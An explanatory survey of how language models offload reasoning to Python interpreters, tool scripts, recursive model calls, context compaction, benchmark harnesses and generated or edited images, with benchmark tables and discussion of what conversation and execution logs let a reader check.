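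A program can compute the answers to all of these tasks, but many questions can't be answered that way. For example, nobody knows how to write a short Python function that reliably detects sarcasm. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model write a call to such a function anyway and then predict the result of that line itself.

In Chain of Code, Python runs the program and keeps track of the variables. When Python reaches a line it can't run, the model uses the question, the earlier lines and the variables' history to generate the new values, and Python continues. In one example, a program counts the fruit in a list that also contains a violin. It calls an undefined function, `is_fruit(object)`. For the orange, the model supplies `True` and Python adds 1 to the count. Chain of Code logs each such judgment separately so that a reader can check it, whereas PAL's model made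 similar judgments while writing the program, without recording them.

Li and colleagues tested several versions with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, on 23 difficult tasks known as BIG-Bench Hard.

| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer with no steps | 55 |
| Prose chain of thought | 72 |
| Code, Python only | 48 |
| Code, model simulates everything and gives only the answer | 57 |
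| Code, model simulates everything and tracks the variables | 63 |
| Code, Python where possible and the model elsewhere | 84 |

Python alone did worst because programs it couldn't run counted as failures, and it failed nearly all the tasks that weren't algorithmic. When the model simulated everything, it scored at least 9 points below ordinary prose, so code without an interpreter was a handicap here. Tong and colleagues found no difference, but they used newer models and only algorithmic tasks. In both studies, the large gains depended on Python. On tasks that are mainly about language, Chain of Code did about as well as prose.

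Whether code or prose works better may also depend on model size. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) trained Llama models to repair faulty code. Models with up to 3 billion parameters did better with a record of tool use than with prose reasoning, while the 8-billion-parameter model did better with prose. The tool records included responses from the environment, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the notation from the effect of that feedback.

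### A proof about token budgets

A theorem from Wu and colleagues states that reinforcement learning on text alone can only change the odds of outputs that the original model could already produce. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) builds on this theorem and offers two proofs that a tool removes the limit.

The first proof uses a hypothetical tool that returns a random but fixed string of *m* bits for each input. A model with the tool can look the string up, while a model without it has to guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is negligible when *m* is large. This is a weak argument about the benefit of calculation, because the tool supplies information that the model lacks and could not work out by reasoning.

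The second proof is about length. Lin and Xu count the tokens in the prompt, in everything the model writes, and in the tool's inputs and outputs, and require the total to stay within a budget *B*. They count solutions that implement the same core algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is feasible if the model has some chance of producing a version that fits the budget.

A model with tools can ignore them, so it has every strategy that a text-only model has, plus others. If an algorithm repeats a step *n* times, a text-only model has to write out each repetition, while a program stays about the same length as *n* grows. For any length limit, some value of *n* makes the written working too long while the program still fits. In the digit-sum program from the previous section, changing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ adds one character, but the number grows from 302 digits to 3,011, and the written working grows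 with it.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The tool is deterministic, and the model has some chance of writing the right program. Nothing in the proof says how large that chance is.
- The data are short or already outside the context window. Lin and Xu give the example of solving *n* linear equations with one library call at constant cost. With 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, the coefficients alone are a million numbers, which have to come from somewhere.
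- The output is short too, because tool outputs count towards the budget.
- The strategy is fixed. A model can add the numbers from 1 to 10 million in one line of prose by using the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Lin and Xu would count that as a different strategy, so their theorem doesn't show that a text-only model can't solve the problem.

They also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to use an interpreter on mathematics problems. On 512 very hard competition problems, with 256 attempts at each, it solved 15.4% that the text-only model never solved and missed 1.8% that the text-only model did solve. The text-only model appears to be Qwen3-8B without the extra training. If so, the difference includes the effect of training as well as the tool. The limit of 16,384 tokens per response was a real constraint.

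### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A public argument in 2025 turned on the same distinction between having a method and carrying it out. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, gave reasoning models puzzles that get harder in a controlled way. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 moves for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15. The program that generates them stays the same:

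```python
def hanoi(n, source, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, target, spare)
        print(n, source, target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, source, target)
```

Shojaee and colleagues barred tools and asked for the complete list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini handled small stacks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero once the stack was large enough. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with 8 disks and in none with 9. The models also began to write shorter reasoning as the stacks neared the size at which accuracy collapsed.

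The researchers then put the algorithm into the prompt, so a model only had to follow it. Accuracy collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. The same happened with a second puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap places, so the result doesn't depend on the Tower of Hanoi's algorithm being famous.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus largely wrote, argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured models' ability to write out long lists of moves rather than their reasoning. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. Accuracy collapsed with far fewer disks than that, which Lawsen attributed to models choosing to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

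Other evidence suggests that length was not the main problem. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first wrong move with 8 disks typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with a 30,000-token limit, and no response reached it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had a model solve the puzzle in stages, but the model still failed once the puzzle was large enough.

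*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a Tower of Hanoi failure that clearly wasn't caused by the model abbreviating its answer. A 4-billion-parameter model made 22 legal moves with 7 disks, then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and claimed at move 63 that it had finished. The shortest solution takes 127 moves for 7 disks and 63 for 6 disks.

Lawsen also changed the task, asking for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did very well, each using under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen reports no exact scores and says there were too few trials for firm statistics. The result is easy to believe because the function is a textbook exercise, but for the same reason it shows only that the models could state the method, not that they could have invented it. Shojaee and colleagues had barred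 tools partly because such programs were probably in the training data.

The two sides disagree about whether to call this a failure of reasoning, but their results are broadly consistent. Models that could write down the method, or were given it, could not carry it out over hundreds of moves. Similarly, Tong and colleagues' models could not work out what their own correct programs would return.

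A third puzzle, River Crossing, doesn't fit this account. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that the versions with six or more pairs had no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them. But models mostly failed with only three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves, so a slip in a long list of moves can't explain the failures. The models had trouble finding legal moves at all, and Lawsen didn't test whether they could write a program to search for them.

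The Tower of Hanoi also shows why Lin and Xu's proof needs short outputs. The function is tiny, but reading its 32,767 printed moves back in would take more than 300,000 tokens, so the saving depends on keeping the moves out of the model's context. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models to solve the puzzle move by move with an external memory. The models generalized to larger stacks less well than they generalized on other tasks, and the paper notes that this is the task whose output grows exponentially.

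### What stays with the model

Together these results suggest that software can do the calculation while the model still chooses the method, in its text or its activations. Tong and colleagues found that 70% of the failures of executed code were programs that ran but returned a wrong answer, and the rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the same division of labor in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of systems built around code. They add that a model's latent reasoning is not itself code, even if code can act on its results.

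The model also decides whether to use the interpreter. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a model worked through a computation in its reasoning and reached a confident wrong answer without ever calling the code tool. With reasoning switched off, the same system called the tool correctly.

Even when a model calls a tool, it may have already done the calculation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that models often use tools to confirm their own conclusions. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compared two models that both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 and were within about a point of each other on two other competition sets. GPT-OSS-120B called a tool on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on only 66.4%, so it evidently handled many problems without one. Lin and Xu trained a model to call the interpreter earlier and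 more often. Its average calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, with no clear change in accuracy.

Tool outputs can also influence the choice of method. In one of Lin and Xu's transcripts, the model derived a candidate value, √3, from a simple case and ran code to test it on others. The results matched, so it stopped exploring and began an algebraic proof. Python supplied the evidence, but the model chose to try √3, selected the cases to test and judged the result good enough.

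## What happens when intermediate results stay in tools, files and variables?

A tool output differs from a chain of thought because the model asked for it but didn't write it. Claude could write as though it had calculated a cosine when it apparently hadn't, but a model can't invent an entry in a log that the interpreter's software keeps. The output alone doesn't show whether later steps depend on it. A script can also pass the output to the next line of code or save it to a file without it ever entering the model's context window.

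### Thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (2022) introduced a format in which the model reads every result. An agent (a model that acts through tools) normally chooses from a set of actions *A*, such as running a search or opening a page. ReAct enlarges this set to *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, so writing a thought also counts as an action, though it changes nothing outside the context window. The model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations, which are the results of those actions. To find out which of two rivers is longer, it might write that it needs the first river's length, search for it, read the figure, and then do the same for the second. ToRA's loop of prose, program and output follows the same pattern.

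The thoughts may matter less than this format suggests. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct on tasks including AlfWorld, a simulated household that the model explores through text. Success depended on how closely the solved examples in the prompt resembled the new problem, not on mixing thoughts with actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, affected the results. A ReAct transcript is therefore a better record of the agent's actions and their results than of why the agent succeeded.

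### Letting a script handle the results

Every observation in ReAct takes up space in the context window, even if the model needs it only once. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of a manager who asks which of 20 engineers went over their travel budget last quarter. With ordinary tool calls, Claude would request each person's expenses separately, read more than 2,000 line items, and add them up itself.

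With programmatic tool calling, Claude writes one Python script that treats the tools as functions:

1. Claude writes the script, and a sandbox starts running it.
2. When the script reaches a tool call, it pauses, and Anthropic's software sends the request to the developer's system.
3. The developer's system returns the expenses to the paused script. They don't enter Claude's context.
4. When the script ends, Claude receives only what it printed, which here is the two or three people over budget.

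Anthropic's sample script adds up everything the expenses tool returns and compares the total with the travel limit. This works if the tool returns only travel expenses. If it also returned software purchases, the script would flag the wrong people, and Claude would not see the line items that could reveal the mistake.

In Anthropic's own tests, average token use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal retrieval test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Anthropic's later documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports more mixed results. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, the method cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, it left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more. In that benchmark, the model makes only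 one or two calls per turn and has to read each result before choosing the next call, so a script can't save any steps. The method saves tokens when there is bulk data the model doesn't need to read, and Anthropic advises against it when Claude should reason about all the intermediate results.

### Five hundred invoices

Suppose a company asks how many of last year's 500 invoices customers paid more than 30 days late. The model writes this script:

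```python
rows = json.loads(await get_invoices({"year": 2025}))
late = [r for r in rows if r.get("days_late", 0) > 30]
print(len(late))
```

The script prints 37, and the model gives that as its answer. Two logs may record the work. The conversation log contains what the model read and wrote, and the execution log comes from the software that ran the script and called the tools.

- Someone reading the conversation log sees the question, the script, the number 37 and the answer, plus any chain of thought that the provider shows.
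- Someone reading the full execution log also sees the call to `get_invoices`, the 500 records it returned, and any errors.
- Neither log lists the 37 late invoices, because `late` existed only inside the running script. To recover the list, someone has to run the filter again with an extra `print`.

The earlier digit-sum program was easier to check because it used no outside data. Here the rerun has to use the saved records, since the live database may have changed. With programmatic tool calling, the developer's system supplies the records, so the developer can save them even though Claude never sees them. Anthropic's containers, the sandboxes where the scripts run, expire 30 days after creation, so an investigator who starts later has to rely on whatever the developer kept.

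The two logs can also support different judgments about the answer. Suppose 20 of the records have no `days_late` value. The second line of the script treats a missing value as 0 and leaves those invoices out, so the true number could be from 37 to 57. A careful reader of the conversation can spot the default value but can't tell whether any records were missing one, while the execution log shows that 20 were. A model that had read the records might also have noticed the missing values.

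### A prompt the model never reads in full

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps even the user's prompt out of the context window. The software stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model the prompt's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code to examine the prompt piece by piece, and the session's variables persist between rounds.

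The code can also call a language model as a function, including in a loop. A script could cut a million-word archive into 500 pieces, ask a second model to summarize each one, and store the summaries in a list. After each round, the main model receives only a short extract of what the code printed. A later version, in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), cuts off printed output at 20,000 characters. When the main model assigns a value to a variable called `Final`, the software returns that value to the user. The answer can therefore be longer than the main model's context window, and the model may not have read all of it.

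The limit on printed output determines how long the main model can work. If its context window holds *K* tokens and each round adds *c* tokens, the model gets at most *K*/*c* rounds. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and 5,000 tokens per round, that is 54 rounds. But each round can start any number of calls to other models, so the main model's window doesn't limit the total amount of text they process.

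Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the code. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model must answer research questions about 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, it must classify nearly every entry in a long list, and in OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
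|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarizing | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no calls to other models | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, an ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did slightly better than the recursive models, so most of the benefit came from keeping the documents outside the context window. On OOLONG-Pairs, by contrast, the input fits easily in GPT-5's window, but GPT-5 still scored almost nothing. A session without calls to other models reached 43.9, which suggests that much of the gain came from having Python do the pairing. The calls helped further because they classified each entry by its meaning, whereas without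 them the model had to search for keywords.

The comparison with summarizing is somewhat unfair, because Zhang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries to save money. OOLONG-Pairs also has only 20 questions. The recursive model with one level of calls cost an average of $0.43 per OOLONG task, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. Across the tests, the recursive model's median run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised its average above that.

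The method can also make reasoning worse in some subjects. On LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long problems with interdependent parts, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% and its chess score from 36.6% to 93.0%. But it lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6% and the computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. When given hints about how to break up the problems, the model scored above its original level in both subjects.

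A reader of the main conversation would see loops, short extracts and a final value. The detailed judgments are in other conversations that the code started, each of which may contain a chain of thought. In the version that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies, a subproblem gets its own context, and only the answer goes back to the parent. The full record is therefore a tree of conversations, and an overseer needs software that saves every branch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that how best to build guardrails for such systems remains "highly underexplored".

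### When the conversation outgrows the window

Compaction shortens text that is already in the context. When a conversation nears the limit, software replaces the older part with something shorter, and the model continues from there. Zhang and colleagues object that compaction assumes some early details are safe to forget, which isn't true of tasks where nearly every line matters.

Whether people can read the replacement depends on the provider. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a readable version. By default, once the input passes 150,000 tokens, Claude writes a summary of the current state of the task, the next steps and what it has learned. The software puts the summary in a labelled block and drops everything before it from Claude's context. A developer can compare the summary with the original conversation.

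OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". Its documentation describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar encrypted block. Encryption keeps developers from reading the contents, but the contents aren't necessarily hidden activations. OpenAI's documentation also refers to the model producing a "summary", so the item may contain ordinary text that OpenAI can read.

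Compaction can leave the original record intact. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing models, keeps every message in its history and shortens only the model's input, according to the institute's *Compaction*. One of its methods removes older reasoning and all but the three most recent tool results from that input. An evaluator may then find a tool result in the log that was no longer in context when the model made a later decision. To explain that decision, the evaluator also needs to know what was in context at the time.

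Inspect can also warn the model before compaction, giving it a chance to save important decisions and discoveries to files. Inspect then removes the saved material from the conversation. The files remain readable and the model can open them again, unlike the encrypted items from OpenAI and xAI.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Its scores compare the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so they aren't simply the share of games solved. Models play through a harness, the software that sends them inputs, carries out their actions and manages their context. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

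The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. In it, Astra carries forward the visible notes it selects throughout a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves Astra's private reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize can't see the preserved state.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
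|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

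OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with Sol that July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

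OpenAI doesn't report a score for either change alone, and ARC Prize doesn't separate them for Astra. The bottom row of the table is some evidence that preserved reasoning isn't the whole explanation. With effort set to "none", Astra presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the gap was still more than 60 points. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses may account for much of it.

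The two harnesses differ in whether they keep most of the model's earlier work or only its notes. These scores don't show that a model works better with a state that people can't read. The preserved reasoning may be ordinary text that OpenAI withholds from outsiders, and it might help just as much if everyone could see it.

The notes are readable with some effort. In one game, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to the mechanisms colored 8 and 10. Someone who knows the game can follow this, though it looks more like algebra than English.

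ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run code and save files. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote `maze_solver.py`, then added `combat_solver.py` and `patrol_solver.py` as it learned more rules. Another file, `sync_state.py`, checked predictions against what happened in the game. Anyone with access to the sandbox could open and run these files.

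## How do models reason with images?

Astra's solver files are text, but a model can also keep an intermediate result as a picture that it edits or draws while reasoning. Su and colleagues describe three ways to do this, using the example of someone who wants to fit a bigger sofa into a cluttered room. The model can call tools that measure the gap in the user's photo and find that it is 1.5 meters wide, while the sofa needs 2 meters. It can write a script that draws a floor plan and try out layouts on it. Or it can generate a new picture of the room with the sofa in place and look for blocked paths.

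The images that models reason with come from different sources. A cropped photo contains only what the camera recorded, a plotted floor plan contains what the code specifies, and a generated room contains whatever the network produces.

### Editing the user's picture

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) announced that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini could crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture in the middle of their chain of thought. The Chinese edition of the post, OpenAI's *图像思考* (2025), includes o3's steps for a photo of a notebook. The user asks what is written on it, and o3 takes 20 seconds:

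1. It loads the photo and finds that the writing is upside down.
2. It rotates the photo.
3. It crops the lower part, where the writing is, and turns the crop the right way up.
4. It reads the crop and answers: "4th February – finish roadmap."

Each edit is an ordinary tool call that returns a picture, which the encoder processes in the same way as the original photo. Cropping adds no information, but a line of handwriting that covered only a few of the encoder's patches in the full photo covers many more once the model crops and enlarges it.

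The pictures are a better record of this episode than the text beside them because they show which edits the model made. The text combines the plan to load the photo with the discovery ("Once I view it, I realize the text is upside down"), so a reader can't tell when the model noticed the problem.

OpenAI reported 95.7% accuracy on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in photos, and called the benchmark largely solved. It also reported that the models made unnecessary image edits, sometimes misread an image they had edited correctly, and could try different visual reasoning steps on each attempt, some of which led to wrong answers. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT.

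In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks o3 to solve a maze and draw the route in red. The model sees black walls on a white background, but when it reads the pixel values in Python, they are all zero, as if the whole image were black. Because this contradicts what it saw, o3 investigates and finds that the white areas are transparent. It then treats transparent pixels as open floor, locates the gaps in the top and bottom walls, and runs a breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start until it reaches the exit. The program finds a route 1,144 pixels long and paints it red. The finished picture only displays the solution Python found, but seeing the original maze helped o3 interpret the pixel values.

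More recent OpenAI and Google models also edit pictures by writing Python. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* says developers can give the model a Python tool to zoom and crop, or leave it out when a single look is enough. Google added a similar feature, Agentic Vision, to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026. According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Google Adds “Agentic Vision” to Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), the model makes a plan, runs Python on the image and adds the result to its context window, and can then repeat the process.

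*Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* explains that Google trained the model to zoom in on fine detail without being asked. A customer that checks building plans improved its accuracy by 5% by having the model crop and inspect areas such as roof edges. Google claims a gain of 5–10% on most vision benchmarks, according to 9to5Google. At launch, however, the model often needed a hint in the prompt before it would rotate an image or do visual arithmetic.

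InfoQ (2026) reports that Gemini can also draw boxes and labels on the objects it is counting, and that Google claims this lets it count the fingers on a hand correctly. The model still judges where the boxes go, but a person can see whether it has marked the same finger twice. Google's *Agentic vision* describes robotics models that use Python in the same way to read instruments and measure fluids.

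Academic groups have also taught smaller models to crop images, often through reinforcement learning. DeepEyes is one example, and *Thinking with Patterns* (2026) cites several others.

### Drawing with code

Cropping doesn't help if the user supplied no picture, or if the picture lacks a line needed for the proof. In *Visual Sketchpad*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o write code that draws, without extra training, by describing the drawing functions in the prompt. To find an angle, ∠*EIC*, in one geometry problem, the model plans to add a line *IX* parallel to an existing line *BD*, writes Python that redraws the diagram with the new line, and looks at the result before working out the angle. Hu and colleagues made this easier by giving the model the code for the original diagram as well as the diagram itself.

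With Sketchpad, GPT-4o improved on all seven mathematical tasks, by an average of about 12 points. Almost half of the combined gain came from maximum flow, a task that asks how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. Accuracy on that task rose from 25.0% to 66.3%, while accuracy on geometry rose only from 62.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4 Turbo, also with Sketchpad, got worse at deciding whether a function is even, odd or neither, falling from 80.5% to 71.5%. These scores compare the whole system with the model alone, so they combine the effect of seeing a picture with the effect of running code.

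Looking at a picture can also replace a more reliable method. Sketchpad plots a function, and the model judges from the shape whether it is convex (roughly, whether its graph curves upwards everywhere). Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people should do this analytically, but the models they tested made too many mistakes in the algebra. A plot shows only part of a function, so it will mislead if the curve bends the other way outside the plotted range.

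For photographs, Sketchpad adds specialist tools, including one that searches 16 overlapping windows of the image for a named object. These tools raised GPT-4o's score on the V\* benchmark from 66.0% to 80.3%. *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (2025) also used Sketchpad, because image generators at the time weren't good enough at fine-grained drawing.

Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MentalThink*, went further and trained a model to draw while it reasons. It uses SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes with positions and sizes. One of their questions shows a bottle photographed from four sides. It asks what someone at the wooden sofa, facing the same way as the sofa, would see to the left of the bottle. A floor plan for this question could look like this:

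```xml
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <rect x="40" y="5" width="20" height="6"/>   <!-- TV and bicycle -->
  <rect x="2" y="20" width="4" height="60"/>   <!-- windows -->
  <circle cx="50" cy="50" r="3"/>              <!-- bottle -->
  <rect x="40" y="88" width="20" height="8"/>  <!-- sofa -->
</svg>
```

The *x* values run from left to right and the *y* values from top to bottom, so the sofa is at the bottom, facing the TV, with the windows on the left, which is correct. Software turns the code into a picture and adds it to the context. The model can then answer or draw a revised version, for up to five turns in total. The same code always produces the same picture, but the software can't check whether the windows belong on the left. If the code had `x="94"`, they would appear on the right in an equally tidy plan.

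Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on about 200,000 examples. A quarter were tasks to copy a picture as SVG, a quarter contained reasoning with SVG written by Gemini 3, and the rest were general spatial questions. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that gave a correct answer three times the weight of an SVG that renders. The reward did not depend on whether the drawing matched the scene.

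Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 76.0% on MindCube, which asks about scenes shown from several viewpoints, and from 31.0% to 55.1% on VSIBench, another spatial test. It barely changed on a third test, MMSI (27.8% to 28.0%). Drawing accounts for only part of these gains. Some training examples came from the training sets of MindCube and VSIBench, and on VSIBench the SVG examples added 13.4 points, the general spatial questions 9.5 and reinforcement learning 1.2.

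A more controlled comparison kept the teacher model and the questions the same and changed only the form of the reasoning.

| Form of the reasoning | MindCube (%) | VSIBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 42.5 | 24.5 |
| Boxes given as coordinates | 41.1 | 17.4 |
| SVG | 57.8 | 39.4 |

SVG leads prose by about 15 points on both tests, but the prose condition was unusually weak. Its instructions barred the teacher from using coordinates or any symbolic layout, and prose scored 24.5% on VSIBench, below the 31.0% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored with no extra training. Coordinates alone can't explain SVG's advantage, since the boxes had coordinates too and did worse than prose. The comparison doesn't show whether the model benefited from seeing the finished picture or just from writing a more detailed description of the scene.

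### Generating pictures inside the network

Some models, called unified models, can produce a picture without drawing software. They generate text and images in one sequence, with a marker that switches from one to the other. Some build the picture from image tokens, much as they build a sentence from text tokens, while others start with noise and remove it in steps. Either way, the finished picture stays in the sequence, and the model can use it when writing the text that follows. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a different arrangement, in which a mainline model uses a tool to request a picture and the tool selects a separate image model.

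*Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) trained Chameleon-7B, a unified model, to show its progress through spatial tasks in pictures as well as words, a method called Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought. Chameleon's image tokenizer, which converts pictures to and from tokens, was trained separately from the rest of the model, so the researchers added a term called token discrepancy loss to the training objective to reduce the mismatch between them. In *ThinkMorph*, Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025) later objected that the method's text consisted of simple action labels that repeated what the pictures already showed, and that the skill hardly generalized beyond its training tasks.

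*Visual Planning* (2025) removes the words altogether. Its plan is a series of pictures, and the model π generates each one from the starting picture *v₀* and the pictures it has made so far:

*v̂ᵢ* ~ π(*vᵢ* | *v₀*, *v̂₁*, …, *v̂ᵢ₋₁*)

The model never states its moves, so a reader has to infer them from the pictures. In a maze, for example, the reader would have to compare two pictures and see that the marker had moved one square to the right.

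ThinkMorph combines text and pictures. Gu and colleagues trained BAGEL-7B, an open unified model, on 24,990 worked solutions, each with text, then a picture, then more text. The pictures show reassembled jigsaws, routes drawn through mazes, boxes around objects in photos, or highlighted parts of charts. The researchers kept only 6,990 of 144,000 existing questions about objects in photos, partly because many were ambiguous or had wrong answers.

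They also trained versions of BAGEL on prose alone and on pictures alone, so this is one of the more useful comparisons between the two media. The scores are percentages.

| Test | No further training | Prose | Pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (VSP) | 0.8 | 49.2 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Small objects (V\*) | 55.5 | 56.0 | 58.6 | 63.9 |
| Jigsaws (VisPuzzle) | 35.0 | 63.5 | 61.3 | 73.8 |
| Jigsaws (BLINK) | 67.3 | 68.7 | 47.3 | 73.3 |
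| Bar charts (ChartQA) | 62.1 | 81.7 | 73.1 | 79.8 |
| Visual details (MMVP) | 70.3 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 82.7 |

The 34.7-point gain that Gu and colleagues emphasize is the average over the first four rows compared with no further training, so it includes the benefit of training on the tasks at all. Compared with training on prose, the average gain on those rows is 15.1 points. Most of that comes from the mazes, without which the average is 7.6 points. Prose added little on the mazes, where pictures alone did almost as well as pictures and prose together.

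Prose did best on bar charts. A model can state in words which bars matter and how tall they are, and a highlighted box only repeats this. The quality of the training examples may also have affected the results. GPT-4.1 wrote the prose solutions by working through the problems, whereas the software that generated the mazes could supply a correct route for the pictures.

ThinkMorph sometimes made kinds of pictures that weren't in its training data. When asked whether a bell pepper was red or yellow, it generated an enlarged view of the pepper. Gu and colleagues compare this to a person looking more closely. But o3 enlarged the notebook using pixels from the user's photo, while ThinkMorph generated its own version of the pepper. If the model had misjudged the color, the enlargement could have repeated the mistake.

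A follow-up, *ThinkMorph-SSL* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows the same risk on a larger scale. For one question, the model merged several views of a room into a panorama that showed a wooden wall and a bottle together, and it correctly answered that the bottle was to the right. For another room, the panorama left out a desk and its monitors and duplicated a sofa, and the model got the direction wrong.

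ThinkMorph-SSL also starts from BAGEL-7B but uses far more training data. The model was first trained to restore 270,896 damaged or scrambled images and to describe each one before and after restoration. It was then trained on 180,490 questions with worked solutions. Gu and colleagues found that, with the same question training, adding the restoration training raised scores on three benchmarks by an average of 6.5 points.

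The full method improved on BAGEL by an average of 11.3 points across twelve benchmarks, partly because BAGEL did badly when it reasoned in prose. On the hardest spatial tests, many of BAGEL's responses ended without an answer. The average gain over BAGEL answering immediately is about 9 points, but ThinkMorph-SSL does slightly worse on three of the benchmarks and almost 6 points worse on a fourth, BLINK. On SpatialViz, where Gu and colleagues report a gain of 20 points, BAGEL was right 33.6% of the time when it answered immediately, compared with 33.2% for ThinkMorph-SSL.

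Generating images also takes time. On V\*, ThinkMorph-SSL took about 62 seconds per question and used nearly all of its computation on the images. Reusing some of the intermediate calculations reduced the time to 21 seconds without lowering accuracy.

### Prose written around finished pictures

The worked solutions in ThinkMorph-SSL read as though a model decided to draw something, drew it, and learned from the result. In fact, a separate model wrote the prose after the pictures and the answer already existed:

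1. Gu and colleagues' software assembles a question, its correct answer and one or more helpful pictures, such as an overhead view rendered from a 3D model of a room.
2. The writer model receives all of this, along with a suggested way to approach the problem.
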